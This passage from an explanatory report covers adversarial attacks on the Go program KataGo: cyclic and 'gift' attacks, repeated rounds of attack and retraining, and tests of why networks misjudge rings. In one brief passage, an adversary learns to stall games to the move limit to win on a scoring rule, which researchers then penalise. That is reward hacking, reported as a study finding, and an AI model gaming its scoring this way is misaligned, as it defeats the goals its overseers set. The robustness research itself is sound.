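The seeded games also took little compute, somewhere between 2 and 8 GPU-days, not counting the work of writing the positions. They were a small part of KataGo's training between the last unprotected network and the May 2023 one, which took about 2,800 GPU-days, almost all of it on ordinary games that the volunteers would have played anyway. The fine-tuned attack took well over a hundred times as much compute as the seeded games. Tseng and colleagues also conclude from their own experiments that blocking a known attack takes little compute compared with finding a new one. But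 Wu could write positions against an attack only after someone had found it.

### The December 2023 network

By December 2023 KataGo had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May network, and it had switched to a more efficient 18-block network design. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the new network was superhuman at 64 visits a move, and they trained two adversaries against it.

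The first adversary was called "continuous" because its victim was repeatedly replaced with the latest KataGo release over several months of training. Training started from the adversary that had beaten the May network and took another 1,098 GPU-days. The continuous adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The continuous adversary made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had blocked many versions of the attack, so the adversary had to rely on one that still worked. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project website, describes a game at 65,536 visits in which the adversary claimed a sizable area in the centre and KataGo formed a loose ring around it by move 98. KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 210, but the adversary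 captured it at move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues wanted the second adversary to find an attack that did not use a cyclic group. They started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before its play had converged on cyclic groups, and trained it against the December network for another 1,697 GPU-days.

Partway through training, this adversary began using long ko fights to drag its games out to the 900-move limit, where the training software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked won at the limit but would be lost if the players finished the game. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced the share of such games from 59% to 22%. The adversary stopped stalling after they made the penalty harsher than that for the heaviest possible defeat.

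The finished adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give it two stones needlessly, in a place where doing so brings a dead group back to life.

A simplified corner, with points labelled as in the first section, shows how this works. The adversary is Black and KataGo is White. Black's group includes the stones on A2 and B2 and has one eye elsewhere. White has stones on B1, C2 and D1, and the last two belong to safe groups. A1 and C1 are empty. Black's group is dead because it cannot make a second eye here. If Black plays A1, White connects the B1 stone to safety by playing C1.

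White has no need to play in this corner, but KataGo plays A1. Its stones on A1 and B1 now have a single liberty, at C1, and Black captures both by playing there. White could capture the black stone on C1 by playing B1, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat the position before the gift, with a white stone on B1 and A1 and C1 empty. Unless White has a threat elsewhere that Black must answer, Black plays B1 next, which makes A1 Black's second eye and brings the dead group to life.

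Go players call this sequence "sending two, returning one". It depends on positional superko, a version of the repetition rule that compares only the stones on the board. Under a version that also considers whose turn it is, White could recapture, but the gift would still waste a turn because the recapture would restore the original position with Black to move.

In one game from the project website, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning had reached 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when losing them did no harm, and kept making the same offer in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top, which meant that the next offer there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and still seemed to be ahead. It made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

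The adversary used 600 visits a move in these games, slightly more than KataGo's 512, so it might have been winning by searching more. Tseng and colleagues tested this by limiting it and two other adversaries from the project to 64 visits. The adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games against KataGo networks using 512.

The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves those rules forbid. Wu looked at the network's raw outputs in these positions and found that its predictions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that similar shapes appear fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless, and that the network had learned to treat them as harmless everywhere. Unlike rings, which are rare in self-play, this shape is common there and harmless in all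 but rare cases, so training on rings was unlikely to correct the mistake.

Search corrects this error fairly easily, however. The loss comes a small, fixed number of moves after the gift, so the attacker can't delay it beyond the depth of the search, as it can in a cyclic attack. The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. This attack would rarely work at the settings used for serious play.

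### The May 2024 network

Tseng and colleagues told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from each to KataGo's training. The continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 one. It lost its advantage much faster than the original adversary had after the first repair. The gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits, although that sample is too small to rule out a win rate of about 1%.

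The researchers then further fine-tuned the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They called this adversary "big" because it made KataGo build a larger, oblong ring. They stopped training it while it was still improving, because games against deeper search had come to require too much compute.

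The table shows the whole sequence. The last column gives only the training that each adversary received after its starting version.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits a move | Adversary's win rate | Added GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 1 (no search) | 5.9% | none |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned original | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned original | 100,000 | 17.5% | 1,155 |
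| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,697 |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% | none |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% | none |
| May 2024 | Big | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |
| May 2024 | Big | 65,536 | 56% | 293 |

The last cyclic attack took the least compute to find, whereas each new one should have been harder to find if retraining were using up the supply. Its 293 GPU-days equal 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, or 9% if we count all the earlier training the attack inherited. These are single runs with different training schedules, so the comparison between attacks is loose. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary was slow partly because it trained against a long series of victims, and partly because it happened to find a narrow version of the attack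 that was hard to improve.

Retraining did help KataGo somewhat. No adversary in the table reached the 97.3% win rate that the original adversary had against Latest at 4,096 visits, and they all won less often as KataGo searched more. But search helped less than it should have. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needed more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome a copy of itself limited to a fixed amount of search.

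The newer attacks also worked on older networks. The big adversary beat earlier 18-block networks as well as the one it had trained against, and the continuous adversary beat every 18-block network released before Wu added its positions to KataGo's training. Wu found that networks from before December 2023 also misjudged the gift positions, although the gift adversary was poor at beating them. So KataGo probably had these weaknesses before the repairs, but nobody had found them.

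Retraining on one kind of ring evidently gave KataGo little protection against others. In one game, the big adversary spent more than fifty moves playing around KataGo's unfinished ring and on the other side of the board before it began the encirclement. It also connected some of its surrounding stones to give them more liberties, which may have meant that KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. KataGo completed the ring at move 198, which made the loss unavoidable, and the adversary captured the ring 35 moves later. A person would have used the same defence here as for the first ring.

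### Pelrine repeats the attacks by hand

Pelrine studied the records of all three new attacks and then tried them himself on the December 2023 network, without computer help during the games.

His March 2024 win over a retrained KataGo, which was playing without search, used the gift attack rather than a ring. He prepared three places where KataGo might give him stones, and turned down the first offer because KataGo could have used a nearby threat to get around the repetition rule. KataGo later made two gifts that brought dead groups back to life, and resigned soon afterwards. He found it easy to induce the mistake but harder to keep the score close enough for the mistake to matter.

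At 256 and 512 visits he failed every time. Tseng and colleagues think the attack at these visit counts requires a balance that is very hard for a person to achieve. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo plays those and doesn't offer the gift. If there are none, it searches the corner more, and its search finds what the gift would lead to. A cyclic attack is simpler because the less KataGo searches near the ring, the better for the attacker.

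The continuous attack was the hardest of the three to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win at 512 visits. He reproduced the shape inside the ring, but KataGo kept responding to the threat in time. In the game he won, his last preparatory move both filled one of the ring's liberties and threatened a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo let him take the tail and then played elsewhere, though saving the ring would have kept it considerably ahead. It chose the same losing move at 4,096 visits. The double threat was Pelrine's own addition, as the continuous adversary does not seem to use one.

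The big attack was much easier. On his third attempt he beat the network at 4,096 visits, eight times as much search as in the continuous game. He mainly had to make the inner group large without letting KataGo invade it, and give his surrounding groups plenty of liberties. He chose the December 2023 network to compare how hard the attacks were, so these games don't show whether a person could beat the May 2024 network.

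### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but not KataGo's strongest overall. In the same month the project released the first of a series of larger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because they would have had to adapt their software first.

In Go Magic's interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". He says there are too many kinds of capturing race to cover by hand. The groups can have different numbers of liberties, shared or separate, and eyes of different sizes. There may be a ko between them, and three or four groups may be involved at once. If a cyclic fight varied in just ten ways with three possibilities each, there would be 59,049 combinations, several times the estimated number of seeded games before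 May 2023. Wu expects the network to keep failing on some rare configurations.

The interview is undated, so his assessment may not cover KataGo's newest networks. On 29 July 2026 the project released its first official version to support transformers, networks in which each point on the board can draw on information from every other point within a single layer. Transformers joined the public training run in August. The project says they are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks, though in September it said they were probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems. The current strongest network is a transformer, and its name includes a count of about 6.5 billion training samples, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network.

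Two other programs provide some evidence about how transformers handle rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In a test on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, the mixed design reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. A transformer program that Tseng and colleagues trained still lost to a cyclic attack. Neither program is a good substitute for KataGo's transformers, which have had far more training.

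Nobody appears to have published an attack on any KataGo network later than May 2024, or a test of one on cyclic positions. The training site's updates since then do not mention cyclic groups. It is not known whether the current network can still be beaten this way, and the lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that it cannot. The gift attack, for example, worked on the December 2023 network, although nobody is known to have seen it in a game before Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary to look for weaknesses.

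## 2024: nine rounds of attack and retraining

Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence they call iterated adversarial training. They trained an adversary against KataGo, retrained KataGo to beat it, trained another adversary against the retrained version, and repeated the cycle for nine rounds. If only a limited number of attacks work, a program repeatedly retrained against new ones should eventually have few weaknesses left.

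### How a round works

The starting pair was Latest, the undefended network from 2022, and the cyclic adversary that had beaten it. They are victim 0 and adversary 0 in what follows. Each round had two steps:

1. The new victim started from the previous victim's weights. It played 82% of its training games against itself and 18% against a frozen copy of the previous adversary, until its win rate against that adversary stopped rising.
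2. The new adversary started from the previous adversary's weights and trained by victim-play against the new victim. The researchers stopped it when it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits, or when it had used up its compute budget.

The researchers chose the 82% after some preliminary tests. When self-play supplied 80% of the training data or less, the network often became much weaker at ordinary Go. At 95% or more, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly. They therefore aimed for 90%. A self-play game yields twice as much data for the policy as a game against the adversary, because the network learns from both players' moves in the first case and only from its own in the second. With 82% of games in self-play, the share of data from self-play is

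$$\frac{2\times 0.82}{2\times 0.82+0.18}\approx 0.90$$

The victim also kept training on old attacks, because its window of recent data was large enough to hold the games from every earlier round. The researchers had not planned this, but they think it helped. The adversary's window was smaller, so its games from one round dropped out during the next.

### Every adversary against every victim

Tseng and colleagues then played each adversary against each victim and arranged the results in a grid. The table below shows the usual winner when the victim has at least 16 visits, with three rounds representing all nine.

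| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim 1 | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| Victim 2 | Victim | Adversary | Adversary |
| Victim 3 | Victim | Victim | Adversary |

In the lower left half, victims face adversaries from earlier rounds and usually win. Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the older ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play very weak Go, and it still lost often when it had only a few visits.

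In the upper right half, adversaries face victims from earlier rounds and usually win. Adversary 9 beat every victim in the series, even at 4,096 visits, so the weakness it exploits was already present in the earlier victims. Older KataGo networks likewise already had the weaknesses that newer attacks exploited.

The diagonal pairs each adversary with the victim it trained against. Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did poorly there once the victim had 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries got stuck during training, rather than that the defence was starting to work, because adversary 9 beat victims 5, 6 and 8.

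Someone who tested victim 9 only against adversaries 0 to 8 would have found it close to unbeatable.

### Attacks on the final victim

The researchers built adversary 9 to test victim 9, and no victim trained against it. It won 59% of games when victim 9 used 4,096 visits and 42% when victim 9 used 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against a victim using more than 512.

Each adversary in the series attacked a ring, but the group inside the ring kept changing. Adversary 1 used a small living group, and adversary 2 a very large one. Adversaries 4 to 6 first claimed territory of their own, then let the victim invade it and cut off a group at the edge. Adversaries 7 and 8 put kos inside the ring. Adversary 9 began with two kos and later replaced them with a diamond of four stones. Tseng and colleagues say a person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat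 them all.

*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game that victim 9 played with 65,536 visits. Adversary 9 finished its diamond on move 39, and the victim had closed a ring around it by move 80. The adversary then let the ring grow and slowly surrounded it. By move 193 the ring could not escape, and the adversary captured it on move 231.

Adversary 9 also won 36% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, even though it had not trained against that network. Training on Wu's seeded positions and the nine rounds of attack and retraining had evidently left some of the same weaknesses.

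A real attacker might have only the finished program, with no earlier versions to practise on. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries without using victims 1 to 8.

The first started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings, but it learned to make them anyway. It leaves so many of its own stones in atari that the researchers called it the atari adversary, and it gets the victim to build the ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. If the opponent plays on one of the two points between the pairs, the owner connects them by playing on the other.

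These joints are normally strong, but in a surrounded ring each connecting move fills one of the ring's own liberties. In one game on the project's website, the ring was in place by move 102, and the adversary began threatening to split the joints on move 217. The victim connected on moves 218 and 220. It could then have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari, but its next move was a fatal mistake, and the adversary captured the whole ring on move 223.

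The second new adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary. The researchers called it the stall adversary because it passes for its first few moves. In one game it didn't place a stone until move 9. Nobody knows whether the passes help. When the adversary plays Black, the victim could pass in reply to the first pass and win immediately because of the komi, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the attack in those games, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training with the changed setting would have produced a different cyclic attack.

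The table gives the results against victim 9. The last column compares each opponent's total training compute with victim 9's. Each opponent's total includes the compute used to train the version it started from.

| Opponent | Victim 9's visits | Opponent's win rate | Share of victim 9's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary 9 | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Adversary 9 | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari adversary | 512 | 81% | just under 5% |
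| Atari adversary | 4,096 | 4% | just under 5% |
| Stall adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stall adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Latest, ordinary play | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |

Victim 9 took 28,296 V100 GPU-days of compute, counting the original training of Latest and the training of all the adversaries that the victims trained against. If that total left out the adversaries, adversary 9's compute would be about a third of its victim's.

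Victim 9 was no harder to attack than Latest when it used little search, but it was clearly harder to beat when it searched deeply. At 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had reached that win rate against Latest. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had beaten Latest almost every time, but neither of the two new adversaries won more than 5% of its games against victim 9.

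Despite those two low scores, victim 9 may still be vulnerable to new attacks at 4,096 visits. Both adversaries had stopped improving when the researchers ended their training, but the original adversary had also stalled for a while before it learned to beat deep search. Small choices in training an attacker can also determine whether it succeeds. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), a study outside Go, tested six defended agents against the same 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings. Most of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were not among the strongest against another.

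### The price in ordinary strength

Retraining made KataGo slightly worse at normal Go. When both used 4,096 visits, Latest won 66% of its games against victim 9. Tseng and colleagues put the difference at 107 Elo points and victim 9's rating at about 5,017, still more than 1,100 points above the best human in 2022.

Few people who use KataGo for practice would notice the difference, but a developer trying to build the strongest program would. Some of the loss may have had other causes. To keep the software simple, the researchers trained the victims under a single set of rules and left out several parts of KataGo's usual self-play, such as handicap games.

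### Attack training took 18 times the compute

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and retraining the victims took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

| Round | Retraining the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
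| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The ratio depends on which adversaries one counts. The 5,114 GPU-days include adversary 9, which no victim trained against, but exclude adversary 0, which victim 1 trained against. Counting only the adversaries that victims faced in training gives 6,332 GPU-days and a ratio of about 22 to 1. The researchers think they wasted 420 GPU-days in round 4 by training the adversary against an unfinished version of the victim.

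Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers probably have the advantage despite this imbalance. A defender who wants to block an attack before anyone uses it needs compute both to find the attack and to train against it. An attacker needs only one attack that works and can build on published ones. The stall adversary took 211 GPU-days beyond the original adversary, less than 1% of victim 9's compute.

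The compute used to train each new adversary varied too erratically to show a trend in either direction. If retraining were leaving fewer attacks to find, each new one should have needed more compute, and the first five rounds fit that pattern. Adversary 1 reached victims with 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days, while adversary 5 used 862 GPU-days and reached only victims with 32 visits. But from round 4 onwards the researchers also turned on a setting that made the victims choose stronger moves during training, and adversary 9 then reached victims with 512 visits in 1,005 GPU-days.

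### Would a larger stock of attacks be enough?

Retraining stopped nearly every attack that the victims had practised against, and nine failed repairs are too few to show that defence is hopeless. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely.

The experiment doesn't show how large the collection of attacks would have to be. Victim 9 had trained against nine versions of the same basic trick and still lost to a tenth. Each adversary took an average of 568 GPU-days, so a hundred more would take about 57,000 GPU-days, over two and a half times the compute used to train Latest. The idea is practical only if finding attacks takes much less compute or the network starts to generalise from the attacks it has seen.

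Research on policy-space response oracles (PSRO) addresses a mathematical version of this question. PSRO keeps a population of strategies and plays them against one another. It uses the results to compute an equilibrium mixture of the population, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, adds it to the population, and repeats. In the nine rounds, by contrast, each adversary trained to beat only the latest victim.

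Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, considered rules that choose the mixture using only results between strategies already in the population. They proved that for any such rule, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every possible strategy. Go has far too many possible strategies for PSRO to add them all.

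The games in this proof are artificial, however, and each is designed to defeat a particular rule for adding strategies. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a different rule can solve games of this kind in at most $S+2$ additions, where $S$ is the number of strategies in the equilibrium mixture. In Go, one perfect strategy is enough, so the limit would be three additions. But using this rule requires knowing the results between all the strategies in the game. A small, well-chosen set of opponents could therefore be enough in principle, though the theorem gives no way to choose one for Go.

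Their method, Global PSRO, approximates the better rule by training several candidate strategies and adding the one that leaves the whole population least exploitable. Their largest test was a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bidding. The population's estimated exploitability was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO after the same amount of play. Goofspiel is tiny compared with Go, and a trial in Go would also need fresh adversaries to estimate exploitability.

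### Remedies that nobody has shown to work in Go

Tseng and colleagues list several other approaches. Researchers have tried some of them in other large games, but nobody appears to have published a test of any of them against cyclic attacks in Go.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents. Its main agents tried to beat every other agent, while "exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Exploiters do much the same job as the adversaries in this section, but they start while the main agents are still learning.

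Recent results raise doubts about whether strong play requires training against a population of opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online war game that trained only against its current self. The program topped the public rankings for ten weeks and beat the best human player 189–67. The paper also cites a study of standard benchmark games in which well-tuned methods of this simple kind were no more exploitable than PSRO. But the Generals.io program faced only people and ordinary bots, and KataGo had also looked unbeatable against such opponents, so the result doesn't establish that plain self-play is safe from a trained adversary.

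Another proposal comes from DeepNash, a 2022 program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Its training uses regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. In a simplified form, each player maximises

$$u(\pi,\sigma)-\eta\,D(\pi,\rho)$$

where $u$ is the player's average result with strategy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, $D$ measures how far $\pi$ is from the reference $\rho$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pulls both players towards the reference, so they settle down instead of cycling as they might in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash then takes the point where they settled as the new reference and repeats the process.

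Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used a related method for Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. They weakened the penalty gradually during training and found that weakening it too fast often left the program easy to exploit. To test whether a human expert could find a weakness, they had Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, play 20 games against it over three weeks. He knew that the program would not adapt, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. He won one game and drew four.

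This is the most relevant of the recent trials, because Niemeijer was deliberately looking for flaws in a fixed opponent. But he had only 20 games, while the original cyclic adversary trained on about a million. Regularisation may also solve a different problem from the one KataGo has. It stops two players from endlessly switching strategies to counter each other, whereas KataGo's self-play hardly ever produced an attack on a ring.

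Latent adversarial training is meant to reduce the compute needed to find attacks. The trainer alters the numbers that the victim's network computes internally until it blunders, then trains it to play well despite the change. This avoids searching for whole games that lead the victim into a blunder, which used most of the compute in the nine rounds. However, some of the internal changes may not correspond to any position that can occur in Go, in which case the network would be learning to resist attacks that nobody could make.

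*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, another way to find weaknesses without training an adversary. MADRID searched for situations that TiZero, a program for simulated football, handled badly. It repeatedly changed the starting positions of the players and the ball, and kept the situations in which a reference player did much better than TiZero. A similar search in Go could supply starting positions like those Wu wrote by hand, but it would need a reference player that judges rings correctly, and it would not show how an opponent could steer a game into the positions it found.

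The last proposal is to let the victim keep learning while people use it, so that an attack might stop working after a few losses. This would suit a program that runs on its owner's servers, where the defender can see the many games an attacker has to play. It would help KataGo much less, because anyone can download a copy and practise against it in private, and the defender would learn of the attack only after it had won a game.

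## Why the programs misjudge cyclic groups, and the test of a different architecture

Each round of retraining corrected KataGo's judgment of some rings but not others. Developers might find a more general fix if they knew why rings cause trouble. Wu proposed an explanation in early 2023, in comments posted under the name polytope on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. It combines the way convolutional layers move information across the board with the scarcity of large rings in the training games. Tseng and colleagues later tested the role of convolutions by building a strong Go program without them.

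### Counting liberties around a ring

Each convolutional layer moves information only one step across the board, and training sets each layer's weights separately. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. KataGo's global pooling sends every point the same summary of the board, so it is poorly suited to tracking one group.

A network like this could count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a total of three reaches a stone from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own, a total of four continues west. Another total runs in the opposite direction, and combining the two gives the liberties of the whole group. The method works if the group branches like a tree, because every total starts at one end stone and finishes at another. A ring has no end stones, so the totals keep going round and add the same liberties on each lap.

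Take 16 stones with three liberties among them, and follow the total that travels in one direction.

| Steps | Stones in an open chain (total at the far end) | Stones in a ring (total at any stone) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 3 |
| 32 | 3 | 6 |
| 48 | 3 | 9 |

The opponent needs three moves to capture either group, but a network that relied on the last total would treat the ring as if it had nine liberties and was in no immediate danger. The total would be correct if the count stopped after exactly one lap, but rings differ in length, and a running total doesn't record where it started.

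The example is simplified, because KataGo's inputs already mark groups with one, two or three liberties. Repeated counting would matter when the ring has four or more liberties and its owner still has time to save it.

Those marks also make the hypothesis harder to reconcile with KataGo's behaviour. Its estimated chance of winning often collapses only one move before the capture, although by then the inputs have probably marked the ring as short of liberties for several moves. If so, miscounting is only part of a wider error in judging how safe the ring is.

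In a later comment, Wu contrasted two rules that a network might learn. The correct one collects all the empty points next to a group and counts each of them once. The other adds up liberties stone by stone:

$$c(s,p)=e(s)+\sum_{t} c(t,s)$$

Here $e(s)$ is the number of empty points next to stone $s$, $p$ is the stone the count came from, and $t$ runs over the other stones of the group that touch $s$. Wu's version also subtracts a correction when one empty point touches the group from several sides. In an open chain, the sum ends at the last stone. In a ring with three liberties, a full lap gives $c = 3 + c$, which no number satisfies. A network with a limited number of layers would stop partway through the calculation.

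Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to explore a set of linked points and forget to mark the ones already visited. Marking them takes extra memory. Wu guesses that the stone-by-stone rule is easier for a network to learn because it doesn't need that memory, and that ordinary games give the network almost no reason to learn the other rule.

The two rules rarely disagree. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common in Go, and a network needs only a few layers to recognise them. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

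Wu thought this account was more than 70% likely to be broadly right, though the details might be wrong. The comparison of the two rules was more speculative, and Wu offered it "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

The post's author doubted that the ring fully explained the error, since KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a surrounding group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo handles those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be responsible. Wu had also edited many misjudged positions so that opposing stones cut the ring while the inner group stayed surrounded, and the error went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group.

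This is good evidence that the closed loop matters, although it doesn't show that KataGo counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also sometimes misjudges a ring with one stone missing, perhaps because the network treats stones that could easily connect as already connected.

### Two channels in layer 26

Wang and colleagues made similar edits and compared what happened inside the network. They ran KataGo without search on pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. In three pairs, one position had a ring and the other had a broken or unfinished version of it. A fourth pair served as a control because the ring was broken in both positions.

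The edits changed very little that matters in Go. In a position built by hand, breaking the ring did not change the score, any group's liberties or the best next moves. In a position from a game between one of the researchers and KataGo, it changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and edited positions very differently.

Each layer of the network the researchers studied produces 256 channels, which are board-sized maps of numbers. Most channels hardly changed when the ring was broken, but at layer 26, two or three changed across the whole board, most clearly the two labelled M4 and K15.

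| Position | Edit | True status of the group | Channels M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead | Large change |
| From a researcher's game | One stone changes colour | Dead | Large change |
| Adapted from an adversary's game | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Fainter change |
| Ring already broken | The latest stone moves | No ring | Nothing unusual |

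The researchers also compared Latest with four earlier and four later versions of KataGo on the ring from the researcher's game. The last two versions, which had trained on Wu's seeded positions, differed from Latest much more than the others did. The newest differed most strongly in the same channels at layer 26, so retraining had altered the network in much the same place as breaking the ring did.

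The study doesn't establish that M4 and K15 cause the mistake. The retrained versions already differed clearly from Latest at around layer 21, and the newest had begun to diverge soon after layer 11. Wang and colleagues say that the problem affects the channels at layer 26 the most, but that those channels may not be its root cause.

The two channels might just encode the network's estimate of who is winning. Breaking the ring changes that estimate sharply, so any channel that encodes it would change too, wherever the error began. Several details fit this reading. The channels change across the whole board, not just near the ring, their sign depends on whose turn it is, and the change is weaker when the group is alive anyway.

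Researchers could test whether the channels matter by copying their values from the broken-ring position into the network while it evaluates the intact ring. If the evaluation then became correct, the channels would be part of the path from the error to the output, though the error could still come from an earlier layer. Wang and colleagues suggested trying targeted changes at layer 26, but they only recorded the channels.

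### Replacing the convolutions

Every program known to be vulnerable in 2023 used convolutions or, in the case of the closed Chinese programs, very probably did, so convolutions were an obvious possible cause. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought the results of retraining looked like an architectural blind spot, with each repair only moving the weakness somewhere else.

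A transformer does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. At each point $i$ on the board it computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then mixes the values from all the points:

$$\text{new data at } i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, however far apart the two points are. This operation is called attention. In principle, a stone on a ring could draw on every other stone of the ring within a single layer, without a total circulating around the ring. But training sets the queries and keys, so a transformer trained on few large rings may not learn to do this. A vision transformer applies attention to an image, or here to a Go board treated as an image.

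Asked about transformers in 2023, Wu had no idea whether they would do better and thought it could go either way.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether a Go program without convolutions would have the same weakness. They followed KataGo's training recipe but replaced the convolutions with a 16-layer vision transformer. The program learned from scratch, only from games against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness by imitating a convolutional program. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 3% of the compute used to train Latest. The transformer was weaker than a convolutional program given the same computation per move, so they let it search deeply to compensate.

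With 32,768 visits a move, the transformer had an estimated rating of 3,877, close to that of the best human players. It ranked among the top players on the KGS server. FAR AI arranged three games against professionals, in which the transformer used 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang (7 dan) and split two games with Ryan Li (4 dan).

The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer needs many more visits than that to play at a top human level. The win rate is low but close to the adversary's 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and in both cases an adversary this weak could hardly have won by ordinary play.

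Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against the transformer, for about 409 GPU-days. The new version won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. It still captured rings, usually on crowded boards and with small groups inside the rings. In one game, the transformer used the usual defence of capturing the inner group, but the adversary placed a new group in the space and captured the ring 80 moves later. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at the same number of visits.

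The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, where information has much less distance to cover, so board size alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions. FAR AI says this rules them out as the root cause, but they may still play a part in KataGo's case, because two networks can fail in the same way for different reasons. The original adversary's few wins are some evidence that the reasons overlap. Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly.

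Li's win in the first game gives another hint about the cause. The transformer went wrong in the Flying Dagger opening, a problem KataGo had needed special starting positions to overcome. The transformer's training didn't include those positions. It developed two of the same weaknesses as KataGo, with a different architecture but a similar method of training.

### A hybrid trained on human games

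*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes an experiment that suggests architecture matters. For the full-size board, the researchers compared ResTNet, a hybrid network with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks, with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players on the online server Tygem, without self-play.

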